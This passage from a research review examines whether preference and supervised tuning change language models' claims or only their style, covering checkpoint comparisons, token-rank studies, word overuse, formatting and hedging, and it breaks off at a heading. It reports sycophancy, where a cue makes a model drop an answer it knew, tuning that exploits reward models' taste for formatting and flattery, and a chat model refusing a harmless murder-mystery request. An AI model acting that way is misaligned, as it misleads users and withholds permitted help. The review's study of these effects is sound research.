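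The effect is small, but the ranges from three training runs of each kind didn't overlap. However, Han's "style" includes length, and a much shorter answer usually contains fewer claims, so the experiment varied coverage as well as wording. It also used SFT, so it didn't test preference tuning.

### Comparing checkpoints stage by stage

Intermediate checkpoints can show at which training stage a change happened. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, made a model abandon an answer it had known. In one series of released checkpoints, the rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Someone comparing only the first and last checkpoints could attribute the change to preference tuning, even though most of it happened before that stage.

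Even a proper stage-by-stage comparison describes only one training recipe. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open model with a released checkpoint for every training stage. Its two versions went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but with different data. In the version trained to reason at length, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity, as measured by embeddings, and DPO another 4%. In the version trained to answer directly, the figures were 38% and 23%. How much DPO appears to change therefore depends partly on how much diversity is left after SFT. The second version's SFT also started from the first version's SFT checkpoint, so the 38% is the net effect of two rounds of SFT.

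It also helps to check that the checkpoints being compared form a sequence, with each trained from the one before. Shypula and colleagues group open models by base model and training method. One group contains Llama 2, two Tülu 2 models trained from it with SFT and DPO, and Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which represents reinforcement learning. Llama 2 Chat wasn't trained from the Tülu models, so differences between it and them may come from the developers' recipes as well as the training methods. The Tülu 3 models in the same study do form a sequence.

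A more tightly controlled design holds even the training answers fixed. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) trained the same checkpoint on the same human-written answers, weighting them either equally or according to people's preferences. In all four settings, preference weighting made the model agree more with new preference judgments and made other human-written answers less probable. Only the weighting differed, so the preferences must have caused the change. But this was weighted imitation, not RLHF or DPO, and the drop in probability may reflect a change in wording, content or both.

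### Confounds

Base models and assistants normally need different prompts. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled four stages of OLMo 2, giving the base model the bare prompt and the tuned models the same prompt inside a chat template, which marks whose turn it is. Differences between the base model and the tuned models may therefore come partly from the template. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* gave all models identical prompts, but this can put a base model at a disadvantage if it has rarely seen the format. A difference that appears under both methods is more convincing. Comparisons between SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints mostly avoid the problem, since both expect a template.

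Length complicates the comparison because longer answers have room for more claims. Han measured how often models volunteered investment warnings, such as that a customer could lose the principal. Style training cut the rate by about 22 percentage points, but it also cut the median answer from at least 1,329 characters to 152. When Han assigned both models the same length, the gap was 3 to 5 points at 400 characters or more and indistinguishable from zero at 200 or fewer. Han's records don't confirm which checkpoint produced these answers, so the numbers are best taken as an illustration. Khoriaty and colleagues instead truncated all answers to a prompt to the same length, but had to drop 111 of their 300 prompts because that length was too short. Both the raw and the length-controlled figures are worth reporting, because controlling for length helps explain why a warning is missing, but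 a user who receives the short answer still doesn't see it.

Style can affect the tools used to measure meaning. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared Markdown and plain versions of identical content in 30 pairs. Four of five language-model judges chose Markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found that writing style also sways such judges when they assess scientific ideas. Both papers are about judging quality, and judging whether two answers agree may be less vulnerable to style. But Han found a similar problem with detectors of content. Agreement between two detectors of investment warnings ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, depending on which checkpoint had written the text. A tool that works well on one checkpoint's answers can fail on another's, so researchers should check it against human labels separately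 for each checkpoint.

Base models also produce more unusable answers. When Shypula and colleagues measured diversity with embeddings, a Llama 3.1 base model looked more varied than its tuned counterparts, although very few of its programs ran. Broken or off-topic text needs its own category, as refusals do, or tuning will seem to have removed claims that the base model never made.

Leading AI companies rarely release the base models behind their main assistants, let alone the intermediate checkpoints, so most stage-by-stage evidence comes from open families such as OLMo and Tülu, often from models with only seven or eight billion parameters. Since the two versions of Olmo 3 changed at different stages with different data, results from open models may not carry over to commercial assistants trained on data that outsiders can't inspect.

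The table below lists the main methods and the questions each can answer. Two more specialized methods are checking how highly a base model ranks each token that its tuned version picks, and using linear probes to read properties such as truth from a model's activations.

| Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a model give each answer? | Semantic classes, with both checkpoints' answers sorted together | Small samples miss rare answers |
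| Has the most common short answer changed? | Reduction to a short standard form | Loses hedges and caveats |
| Which claims has a long answer gained or lost? | Claim decomposition | Extraction misses claims, and longer answers contain more of them |
| Does a reward model respond to style or to claims? | Controlled rewriting | Rewrites change other things too |
| Can the style of training answers change a model's claims? | Training on restyled answers | Restyling may drop claims |
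| Which training stage caused a change? | Comparison of consecutive checkpoints | Few developers release them, and results depend on the recipe |

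## The case that tuning changes mainly style

The best-known version of the "just style" view is the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). They argued that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", the stage that produces the base model, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. By alignment they meant SFT and preference tuning together. If they were right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

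Other researchers added evidence over the next year or so, and the full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A base model already has nearly all the knowledge that its tuned version uses.
2. A thousand examples, or even a good prompt, can make it a capable assistant.
3. At most positions in an answer, the base model would have picked the same token as the tuned model.
4. Where the two differ, the tokens are mostly greetings, connectives and disclaimers.
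5. So tuning changes mainly style.

The evidence for the first four statements is fairly good, at least for chat with 2023 models. However, the conclusion also depends on two assumptions. The first is that a small change to a model or its text must be a change of style. The second is that the knowledge in a model determines what it asserts. But a base model may contain all the knowledge behind an answer and still give that answer only 30% of the time, and tuning can make it the usual answer.

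### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, without preference tuning. Most of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. They kept the prompts varied and the style of the answers uniform.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model tuned from the same LLaMA on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, using sixteen times as many examples didn't raise the helpfulness scores that ChatGPT gave. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Adding 30 sample dialogues raised the share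 of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%.

This is good evidence that SFT needs little data to produce answers people like, but much weaker evidence about preference tuning. LIMA and DaVinci003 came from different base models, so we can't tell from comparing them what RLHF did to DaVinci003's claims. The crowd workers also judged which answer was better, not whether the two answers agreed.

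### Looking up the tuned model's tokens in the base model

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compares tuned models with their base models token by token. The tuned model first answers a question by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. At each position, the base model receives the same question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and ranks the possible next tokens. The position is "unshifted" if the tuned model's next token ranks first, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower.

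Across 1,000 prompts, the base model Llama 2 7B ranked 77.7% of its chat version's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Tokens outside the top three, called shifted tokens, made up about 5% to 8% of the total in all three pairs of models tested. Common ones included "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To", along with openings such as "Thank" and "Hello". Words carrying information were mostly not shifted. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model gave its top rank to every token in the name "Chihuahua" and in the animal's weight and length. The base and chat models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

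Of the three tuned models, only Llama 2 Chat had gone through preference tuning, and comparing it with its base model measures the combined effect of SFT and RLHF. Vicuna and Mistral Instruct had only SFT. Since all three pairs gave similar figures, the method cannot show what preference tuning contributed.

### What a prompt can do

If the knowledge is already in the base model, a prompt might be enough to bring it out. Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens with general instructions and three chatbot-style sample answers. Language-model judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. The Mistral 7B base model with this prompt averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral Instruct. Llama 2 70B with the prompt averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for its chat version. The smaller Llama 2 7B scored slightly lower with the prompt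 than its chat version did. Human annotators also compared the prompted and tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, and called 71% and 75% of the pairs ties.

So some base models could already produce answers about as good as those of their tuned versions. But the prompt changed more than their style. One of its three sample answers is a refusal to help a user torture a friend who stole money, and its instructions allow the assistant to refuse controversial topics. Llama 2 70B's safety score rose from 1.50 with a bare template to 4.96 with URIAL. A model that starts refusing malicious requests it used to comply with has changed what it tells people, even though its weights are the same. Llama's factuality score also rose, from 3.78 to 4.65, though GPT-4 may have scored the answers higher partly because they were more polished.

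Lin and colleagues didn't recommend prompting for everything. They wrote that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

### Why a few tokens can change the claim

The base model ranks each token after reading the tuned model's preceding words, which makes agreement much easier. When Lin and colleagues asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral 7B with URIAL correctly answered that it had become Meta, while Mistral Instruct answered that it had not. They suspected that SFT had made the model forget. If the base model were given the false answer, then after "No, Facebook" it might well rank every token of "did not change its name" first, since that is how such a sentence usually continues. Only "No" would then count as shifted, and the statistics would show near-perfect agreement between the two models.

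If the base model wrote its own answer, its text would soon diverge from the tuned model's. If the two models disagreed independently at each token, always at Lin and colleagues' average rate, they would write the same first ten tokens only about 8% of the time (0.777 to the tenth power). The real figure is probably lower, because disagreements are more common at the start. The method leaves out the answers that the base model would have written after diverging.

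The share of shifted tokens also doesn't measure how many claims changed. In a 100-token answer about whether a patient can combine two drugs, changing "can" to "cannot" shifts one token, or 1% of the text, and reverses the advice. An average shifted share of 5% to 8% could include several such changes in an answer of that length, or none.

The label "stylistic" also covers a lot. Lin and colleagues applied it to safety disclaimers and treated refusal tokens as part of the same superficial change. Many of these tokens open passages that affect content, commitment or coverage:

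| Shifted token | What it often begins | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| "Thank", "Hello" | A greeting | Wording |
| "However" | A qualification | Coverage or commitment |
| "Remember" | A closing reminder | Coverage |
| "sorry", "cannot" | A refusal | Whether the answer makes the requested claims at all |

One example in the URIAL paper shows a difference that goes well beyond style. Asked for a creative twist for a murder mystery, Llama 2 70B Chat refused on the grounds that murder mysteries might cause harm, and suggested a scavenger hunt instead. The base model, prompted with URIAL, offered ten twists.

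Finally, ranks don't show how much probabilities change. In an answer about who created Superman, the tuned model wrote "two American comic book artists and writers". At the word "artists", the base model gave "writers" a probability of 58% and "artists" 13%, while the tuned model gave "artists" 48% and "writers" 45%. The probability of "artists" had more than tripled, but the position counted only as marginal because the base model already ranked the word third. The difference is harmless here, but the same change from "safe" to "toxic" would also count as marginal. Ranks also don't show when the output probabilities narrow, since a token whose probability rises from 55% to 95% is ranked first in both cases.

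Some of these problems make tuning look too superficial, but the difference in prompts may do the opposite. The two models received different templates, and in the Superman example the chat model also received a long instruction to be safe and honest. Some of the shifted tokens may therefore come from the prompts rather than from tuning.

### Small interventions with large effects

In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) used the finding about shifted tokens to combine two models. A large base model writes the answer, but whenever the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, such as 30% or 40%, a small tuned model supplies the next word. This happens at about 10% of tokens. In their analysis, a threshold of 50% caught more than 80% of the shifted positions while flagging only 11% of all positions.

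The table gives the average scores on 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

| Model family | Large base model | Small tuned model | Large base model, nudged | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

On a test of joining the last letters of several words, the large Gemma base model scored 6.7% and the small tuned model 4.7%, but together they scored 86%. The small model can't have just supplied the answers, because it rarely got them right on its own.

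Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis can reasonably cite these results, since most of the ability seems to have come from the base model. But the results also weaken the inference that tuning leaves claims unchanged because few tokens are involved. In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a team and 26 get called back. Llama 2 70B immediately answered that 21 students didn't make the cut. Inserting a few words, including seemingly stylistic phrases such as "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", helped it work through the problem and reach the correct answer, 17.

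The size of the gains calls for some caution because part of the improvement came from getting the model to answer at all. The Gemma base model scored 21% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions where guessing would earn about 50%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

Researchers have since tested more directly whether changing few tokens means changing little, though for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and not for preference tuning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way. On competition mathematics, the next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. Yet when the team put a small share of the trained model's token choices into the base model's answers, this gradually recovered the gain in accuracy.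 Putting a similarly small share of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers erased the gain. The final answer to a mathematics problem is a claim, so in this experiment a few tokens could determine whether a model's claim was true.

*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applied Lin and colleagues' rank method to SFT and to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm used here to reward correct answers.

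| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

GRPO shifted far fewer tokens than SFT but raised average mathematics scores more in all three models trained. The number of shifted tokens is evidently a poor guide to how much a model's answers have changed. The starting models had already been through post-training, so these figures don't measure the full change from a base model.

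Zhang and colleagues also found that SFT mostly shifted words for describing tasks, such as "requested" and "grid", while GRPO shifted words for calculation, such as "count" and "sum". They concluded that SFT teaches more of the training data's surface style and that GRPO makes targeted changes to reasoning. That may be right, but lists of words are weak evidence. *Sparse but Critical* reports that "the" was among the most frequent words at strongly changed positions, although most occurrences of "the" barely changed. How much a word changed depended on its place in the reasoning. The same caution applies to Lin and colleagues' list of stylistic tokens.

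### What more training adds

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA's tests mostly covered chat, where style counts for a lot. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy kept rising, roughly as a power law in the number of examples. They then used GPT-4o to classify the errors on the mathematics and multi-step questions. Most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more examples.

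A copy of Llama 3 8B trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples got 14.7% of test problems right, while a copy trained on 1,000 mathematics problems got 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's own instructions for judges, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time. It did favor the more accurate copy on the multi-step questions. Even so, the overall result makes LIMA's popularity with raters weaker evidence of the quality of its claims, particularly on questions that raters can't easily check.

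In another experiment, training changed a model's answers without teaching it the facts in question. The researchers wrote questions about 100 news events from after the base model's cutoff date. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. A version trained to answer multi-step questions, using data with no information about those events, answered 32% correctly. It may have learned to reason better or to use an ability it already had, but users would read different claims in either case.

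All of this concerns SFT. For preference tuning, Lambert's *Beyond "Just Style"* gives a rare comparison of consecutive checkpoints, in which Tülu 3 70B explains RLHF before and after DPO. Lambert judges that the two answers contain similar information, but that the later one is longer and has more structure and formatting. His description is reasonable, and the example is probably the best illustration of the "just style" view applied to preference tuning.

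On a closer reading, the answers still differ in coverage. Only the SFT answer mentions prosthetics control as an application. The DPO answer adds recommendation systems and describes inverse reinforcement learning, a way to infer goals from human actions, so neither answer entails the other. But with one sample from each checkpoint, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Lambert objects mainly to the word "just". He argues that style is closely tied to the information it conveys and has value of its own, since people buy new books that retell familiar stories, and a clearer or livelier answer is a better product. This is a persuasive defense of preference tuning, but it doesn't settle whether tuning changes a model's claims, because an answer can become much more useful while asserting exactly what it did before.

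He also cites a side effect that is harder to attribute to style. Developers of Alibaba's early Qwen models reported that DPO improved the models' results in human preference tests but worsened them on benchmarks. If the benchmarks scored answers correctly regardless of format, DPO must have made some right answers wrong. The report doesn't break down the results, so it is also possible that DPO changed the format of some answers in a way that caused scoring errors.

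### Superficiality as program length

Some of this dispute comes from the hypothesis being vague about "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated it in terms of information. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

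Here T is the task, δ is a target score, θ is the model's weights, and P_θ is a program that can use those weights. The complexity is the length in bits of the shortest such program that reaches the target score on the task. The hypothesis is then that, with a base model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones.

The definition puts the earlier kinds of evidence on one scale, because a prompt, a set of training examples and a set of weight changes can each be compressed into a program and compared by length. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers looked for the shortest programs they could find, which gives an upper bound on it.

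The base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of only 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model, OLMo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took about 151 kilobytes, and longer programs helped little. This answers part of Raghavendra and colleagues' objection. A task may need much more information for an excellent score than for a good one, so accuracy can keep rising with more examples even if the first large gain takes little information.

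Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared checkpoints before and after post-training. The base version of SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score on the mathematics problems, 58.4%. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and increasing the program size beyond about a kilobyte made little difference to its score. The researchers take this to mean that post-training makes abilities from pretraining much easier to reach. However, post-training included training data for this benchmark, which may explain part of the drop in program size. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

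Even with these limits, this hypothesis is clearer than the 2023 one and has stronger evidence. But it concerns how much information is needed to reach a score, and changing what a model asserts can take very little information. For example, the instruction "Say that the drug does not work." has 32 characters, or 256 bits without compression, and adding it to a prompt could reverse the answer a patient gets.

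## Changes in vocabulary, grammar and format

Tuned assistants write differently from base models, as researchers can show by counting words, clauses and bullet points. The training stage that causes these differences is harder to identify, because few of the studies compare consecutive checkpoints.

### Overused words

The best-known example is "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts of mostly biomedical papers and found 21 words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. "Delves" rose from 0.2 to 14.4 occurrences per million words. The 21 words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and other likely training data than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They also weren't especially common in any variety of English the researchers checked, which counts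 against a popular theory that raters in countries such as Nigeria passed on their own vocabulary.

A test on Llama 2 suggested that the cause was in the training that followed the base model. The base version predicted human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions of them about equally well, while the chat version predicted ChatGPT's clearly better. Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters liked the words. ChatGPT wrote two abstracts for each of 30 papers, one with at least three of the words and one with none, and participants in India chose between them. The 607 usable ratings showed no clear preference. When the first sentence contained "delve", participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time, perhaps because some already knew the word as a sign of AI writing. The design was also flawed, because forcing in a word like "surpasses" where it doesn't fit makes an abstract worse.

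Their second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), avoided forcing words into texts. It first had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B each continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words and the base version 0.6 times. For the verb "underscore", the figures were 124.9 and 4.3. Of the 814 words that the tuned version used significantly more often than the base version, 813 were also more common in its continuations than in the real second halves.

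To imitate preference tuning, the researchers had the tuned model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded versions with well-known flagged words such as "delve", then picked 30 pairs of versions that were similar in length but differed most in their use of the other flagged words. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. In 4,039 usable ratings, participants preferred the version with more flagged words 52.4% of the time.

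Even a preference this small could matter. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, that gap would raise the favored version's probability relative to the other by a factor of about 2.6. But the evidence for the preference is weaker than the reported significance level (p < 0.01) suggests, because the test treats every rating as independent even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above chance. The preference was also reversed for pairs featuring "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most. Participants chose the "nuanced" version only 46.6% of the time.

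Juzek and Ward attribute the difference between the two Llamas mainly to preference tuning, because SFT isn't known to cause word overuse. More recent evidence makes that assumption doubtful. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked each checkpoint of OLMo 3.1 32B to "Pick a word" 200 times. The base model never answered "serendipity". After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%. DPO then cut its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, so SFT didn't simply teach the model to copy a frequent word. This is one word in one model, and two smaller models never produced it at any stage, but in this case preference tuning weakened a verbal habit that SFT had introduced.

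Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, found that SFT and DPO both increased use of the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", a phrase that readers often cite as a mark of AI writing. All five open model families they tested used it more after SFT than before, and the two with DPO checkpoints used it still more after DPO. In those two families' preference data, the chosen answers were 15% and 27% more likely than the rejected ones to contain the phrase, though the researchers note that this is only a correlation. The open models account for little of the phrase's overuse, since most of them still used it less than human writers did, while five commercial models used it at 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate.

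### Grammar and register

In linguistics, a register is a variety of language suited to a situation, such as conversation or academic prose. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) tested how well models keep to a register. They gave six models passages of about 500 words from human texts, in genres including fiction, news and television scripts, and asked for 500 more words in the same style. They then counted 66 mostly grammatical features in the models' text and compared the results with the human author's own continuation.

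The base versions of Llama 3 stayed fairly close to the human rates. The tuned versions and GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") two to five times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "consumption", 1.5 to 2 times as often. Their prose was therefore dense and noun-heavy even where the original was informal. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts, whatever the genre. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

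Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on 16 models and found that most moved English texts from a conversational style towards an informational one. The same researchers report in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) that base models generally matched human style better than tuned ones. Only the tuned models needed an instruction to continue the text, so the difference in prompts may explain some of the gap. Both projects measure the effect of post-training as a whole.

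Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, had models write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* stories and analyzed every sentence with a formal grammar of English. They compared base models from 2023 or earlier with newer, tuned models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The newer models used a narrower range of constructions and word types. Their sentences averaged 26 to 30 tokens, up from 18 to 19, and sentences of 15 tokens or fewer fell from over a third of the total to 4% or less. In the newspaper itself, about a third of sentences were that short in both periods. But the newer models also differed in training data and often in size. They were also told to write "one paragraph of several sentences", while the base models had only a headline and three words to continue. The study therefore can't separate the effect of tuning from these other differences.

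Longer replies can also make tuned models appear to mirror a user's grammar more than base models do. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) measured how often a model's reply in a conversation reused grammatical patterns from the human's previous turn. The tuned model reused more in all eight pairs of base and tuned models, but its replies also shared more patterns with unrelated turns, because they contained more grammatical structure. When Eberstadt held the number of patterns in the reply constant, the odds of reuse were about 40% lower for tuned models than for base models.

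### Lists, headings and em dashes

The evidence on format better isolates the effect of preference tuning, because some researchers started from a model that had already been through SFT and other tuning. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to Llama 3 8B Instruct, using a reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. The share of answers with bold text and lists rose, although the starting model already used both heavily. It rose even when they removed examples with such formatting from the reward model's training data.

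Tuning follows the particular preferences in the data, at least roughly. In the multilingual part of the *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) dataset, preferred answers had 263% more headings than rejected ones, but only 7% more list items. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct used more headings and, in most tests, fewer list items after the researchers tuned it with a reward model trained on multilingual data. It also used less bold text, although the preferred answers had more of it than the rejected ones.

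Post-training can also remove em dashes, which people associate with AI writing. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write essays. The base model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the tuned model used none. Headings, bullet points and similar features fell from 28 to 5. The base model's rate is based on only four dashes in 8,186 words, but tuned Llama models also produced none in about 40,000 words of other essays. GPT-4.1, by contrast, used 10.6 per 1,000 words, compared with an average of 3.2 in a sample of published human essays. Freeburg attributes both results to RLHF, but the Llama comparison covers all of post-training, not just RLHF, and OpenAI hasn't released a base version of GPT-4.1 for comparison.

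### What raters and reward models favor

People tend to pick longer answers. Zhang and colleagues found that in about 50,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two assistants' replies, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. A longer answer may say more, so this doesn't show that people like length for its own sake. To test format alone, the researchers removed a feature such as bold text from answers that contained it and left everything else the same. A judge indifferent to format would choose the formatted version half the time.

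| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |

The last three are open reward models. They all give higher scores to bold text but differ on emojis, so the same starting model could end up with a quite different style depending on which one its developers used.

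In the Mandarin study, Peng and colleagues ran a similar test of phrasing by changing "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X", which keeps both claims and changes only their order. Where the phrase was optional, three of five reward models preferred the original order in 68% to 77% of non-tied comparisons. A fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth preferred the reversed order.

Reward models can also exaggerate human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double-rewriting method from *RATE* to make answers longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. Preference models, meaning reward models and language-model judges, chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. They contradicted the majority of human raters in 39.4% of all cases. Reward models and people largely agreed about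 structure, but they disagreed about jargon and vagueness more than half the time. People had favoured jargon only slightly in the reward models' training data, choosing the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when just one of the two contained it.

A small amount of biased preference data can make a reward model favor a particular format. When Zhang and colleagues added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, making up 0.7% of the training data, the resulting reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. They argue that tuning then exploits such preferences because format is easier to change than quality. This fits the tuning formula, since a model may already give bulleted answers fairly often but almost never answer a hard question correctly.

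### Whether the claims survive

Replacing "examine" with "delve into" or adding bold text doesn't change an answer's claims, but changing other features in these studies, such as length, can alter what the answer asserts. When Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened the sentence "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health", the new version added a claim by specifying at least 30 minutes a day, and a hedge by saying that people "may experience" the benefit.

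"Not X, but Y" also makes one more claim than "Y" does, because it denies X. Among the uses that Peng and colleagues classified, nothing in the context had raised X in 24% of those by commercial models and 12% of those by humans. One model wrote that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was "not because he finally won", a view that nobody had put forward. The researchers judged only four of 307 uses defective, for instance because they denied something true, so the extra claims were mostly harmless. But two language-model judges preferred answers that kept such unprompted denials to answers that left them out, though one did so only slightly. If reward models do the same, tuning will reward the phrasing and add claims as a side effect.

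Claims can also disappear. Gude and colleagues found fewer names, dates and measurements in the newer models' news paragraphs, and very few quotations in GPT-4o's. They suggest this is because developers had trained the models to avoid factual errors, but they didn't test this explanation. According to *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), models asked to improve scientific writing often remove references, so the prose may read better but be harder to check.

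The most direct evidence that restyling can alter meaning comes from editing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three commercial assistants revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison, and dropped the "perhaps". The researchers also compared embeddings of the essays before and after revision, and found that the assistants' edits moved the text further than the students' own revisions did, and in a more uniform direction. Embeddings respond to style as well as meaning, so the individual examples are stronger evidence of changed meaning than the averages.

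A much larger study, reported in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), produced more reassuring results. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human texts. Variation in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, but 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. The two studies' results are compatible, because most rewrites may keep the gist while some reverse a particular claim, which a general similarity score can easily miss. Both studies compared assistants' rewrites with human originals and did not test a base model. Neither can show that tuning caused the distortions, because a base model given the same editing prompt might distort the essays just as much.

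## Hedging and stated confidence

The "perhaps" that Claude Haiku dropped from a student's essay was a hedge, and style and assertion are hardest to tell apart in hedges. Several studies report that preference tuning discourages hedging, yet a common complaint about tuned assistants is that they hedge too much. Part of this conflict arises because people use "hedging" for three different things.

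### Three things called hedging

An epistemic hedge expresses doubt about a particular claim, as in "The drug probably works". A disclaimer is a general warning that covers a whole answer, such as "Consult a professional before taking any medicine". A vague statement makes no specific claim, as in "Many factors affect how people respond to medicines".

Only the epistemic hedge reliably lowers commitment. A disclaimer mostly affects coverage or wording, as "ask your doctor" did in the earlier drug example. Vagueness changes the content. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare the claim that exercise reduces visceral fat, and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, with the claim that it "supports health, and enhances well-being". The vague claim has no "may" or "perhaps" and is stated with full commitment, but it is so unspecific that hardly any evidence could refute it.

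Researchers sometimes conflate general disclaimers with hedges about specific claims. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) describes Llama 3.3, Apertus and Gemma 4 as models that "hedge" because they often attached disclaimers to their translations, which Qwen3 never did. A court can't tell from such a disclaimer which sentence of the translation is doubtful. Disclaimers were also far more common on translations than on summaries, whereas the models that refused did so less often when translating.

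Even a careful definition of hedging can mix up how sure a speaker is with what the speaker claims. A scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) counts "I think", "often" and "in some cases" as hedges, and excludes filler that doesn't really limit certainty. But "I think" lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim, while "in some cases" changes it to a weaker claim, which the speaker may be quite sure of.

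### Counting expressions of certainty and doubt

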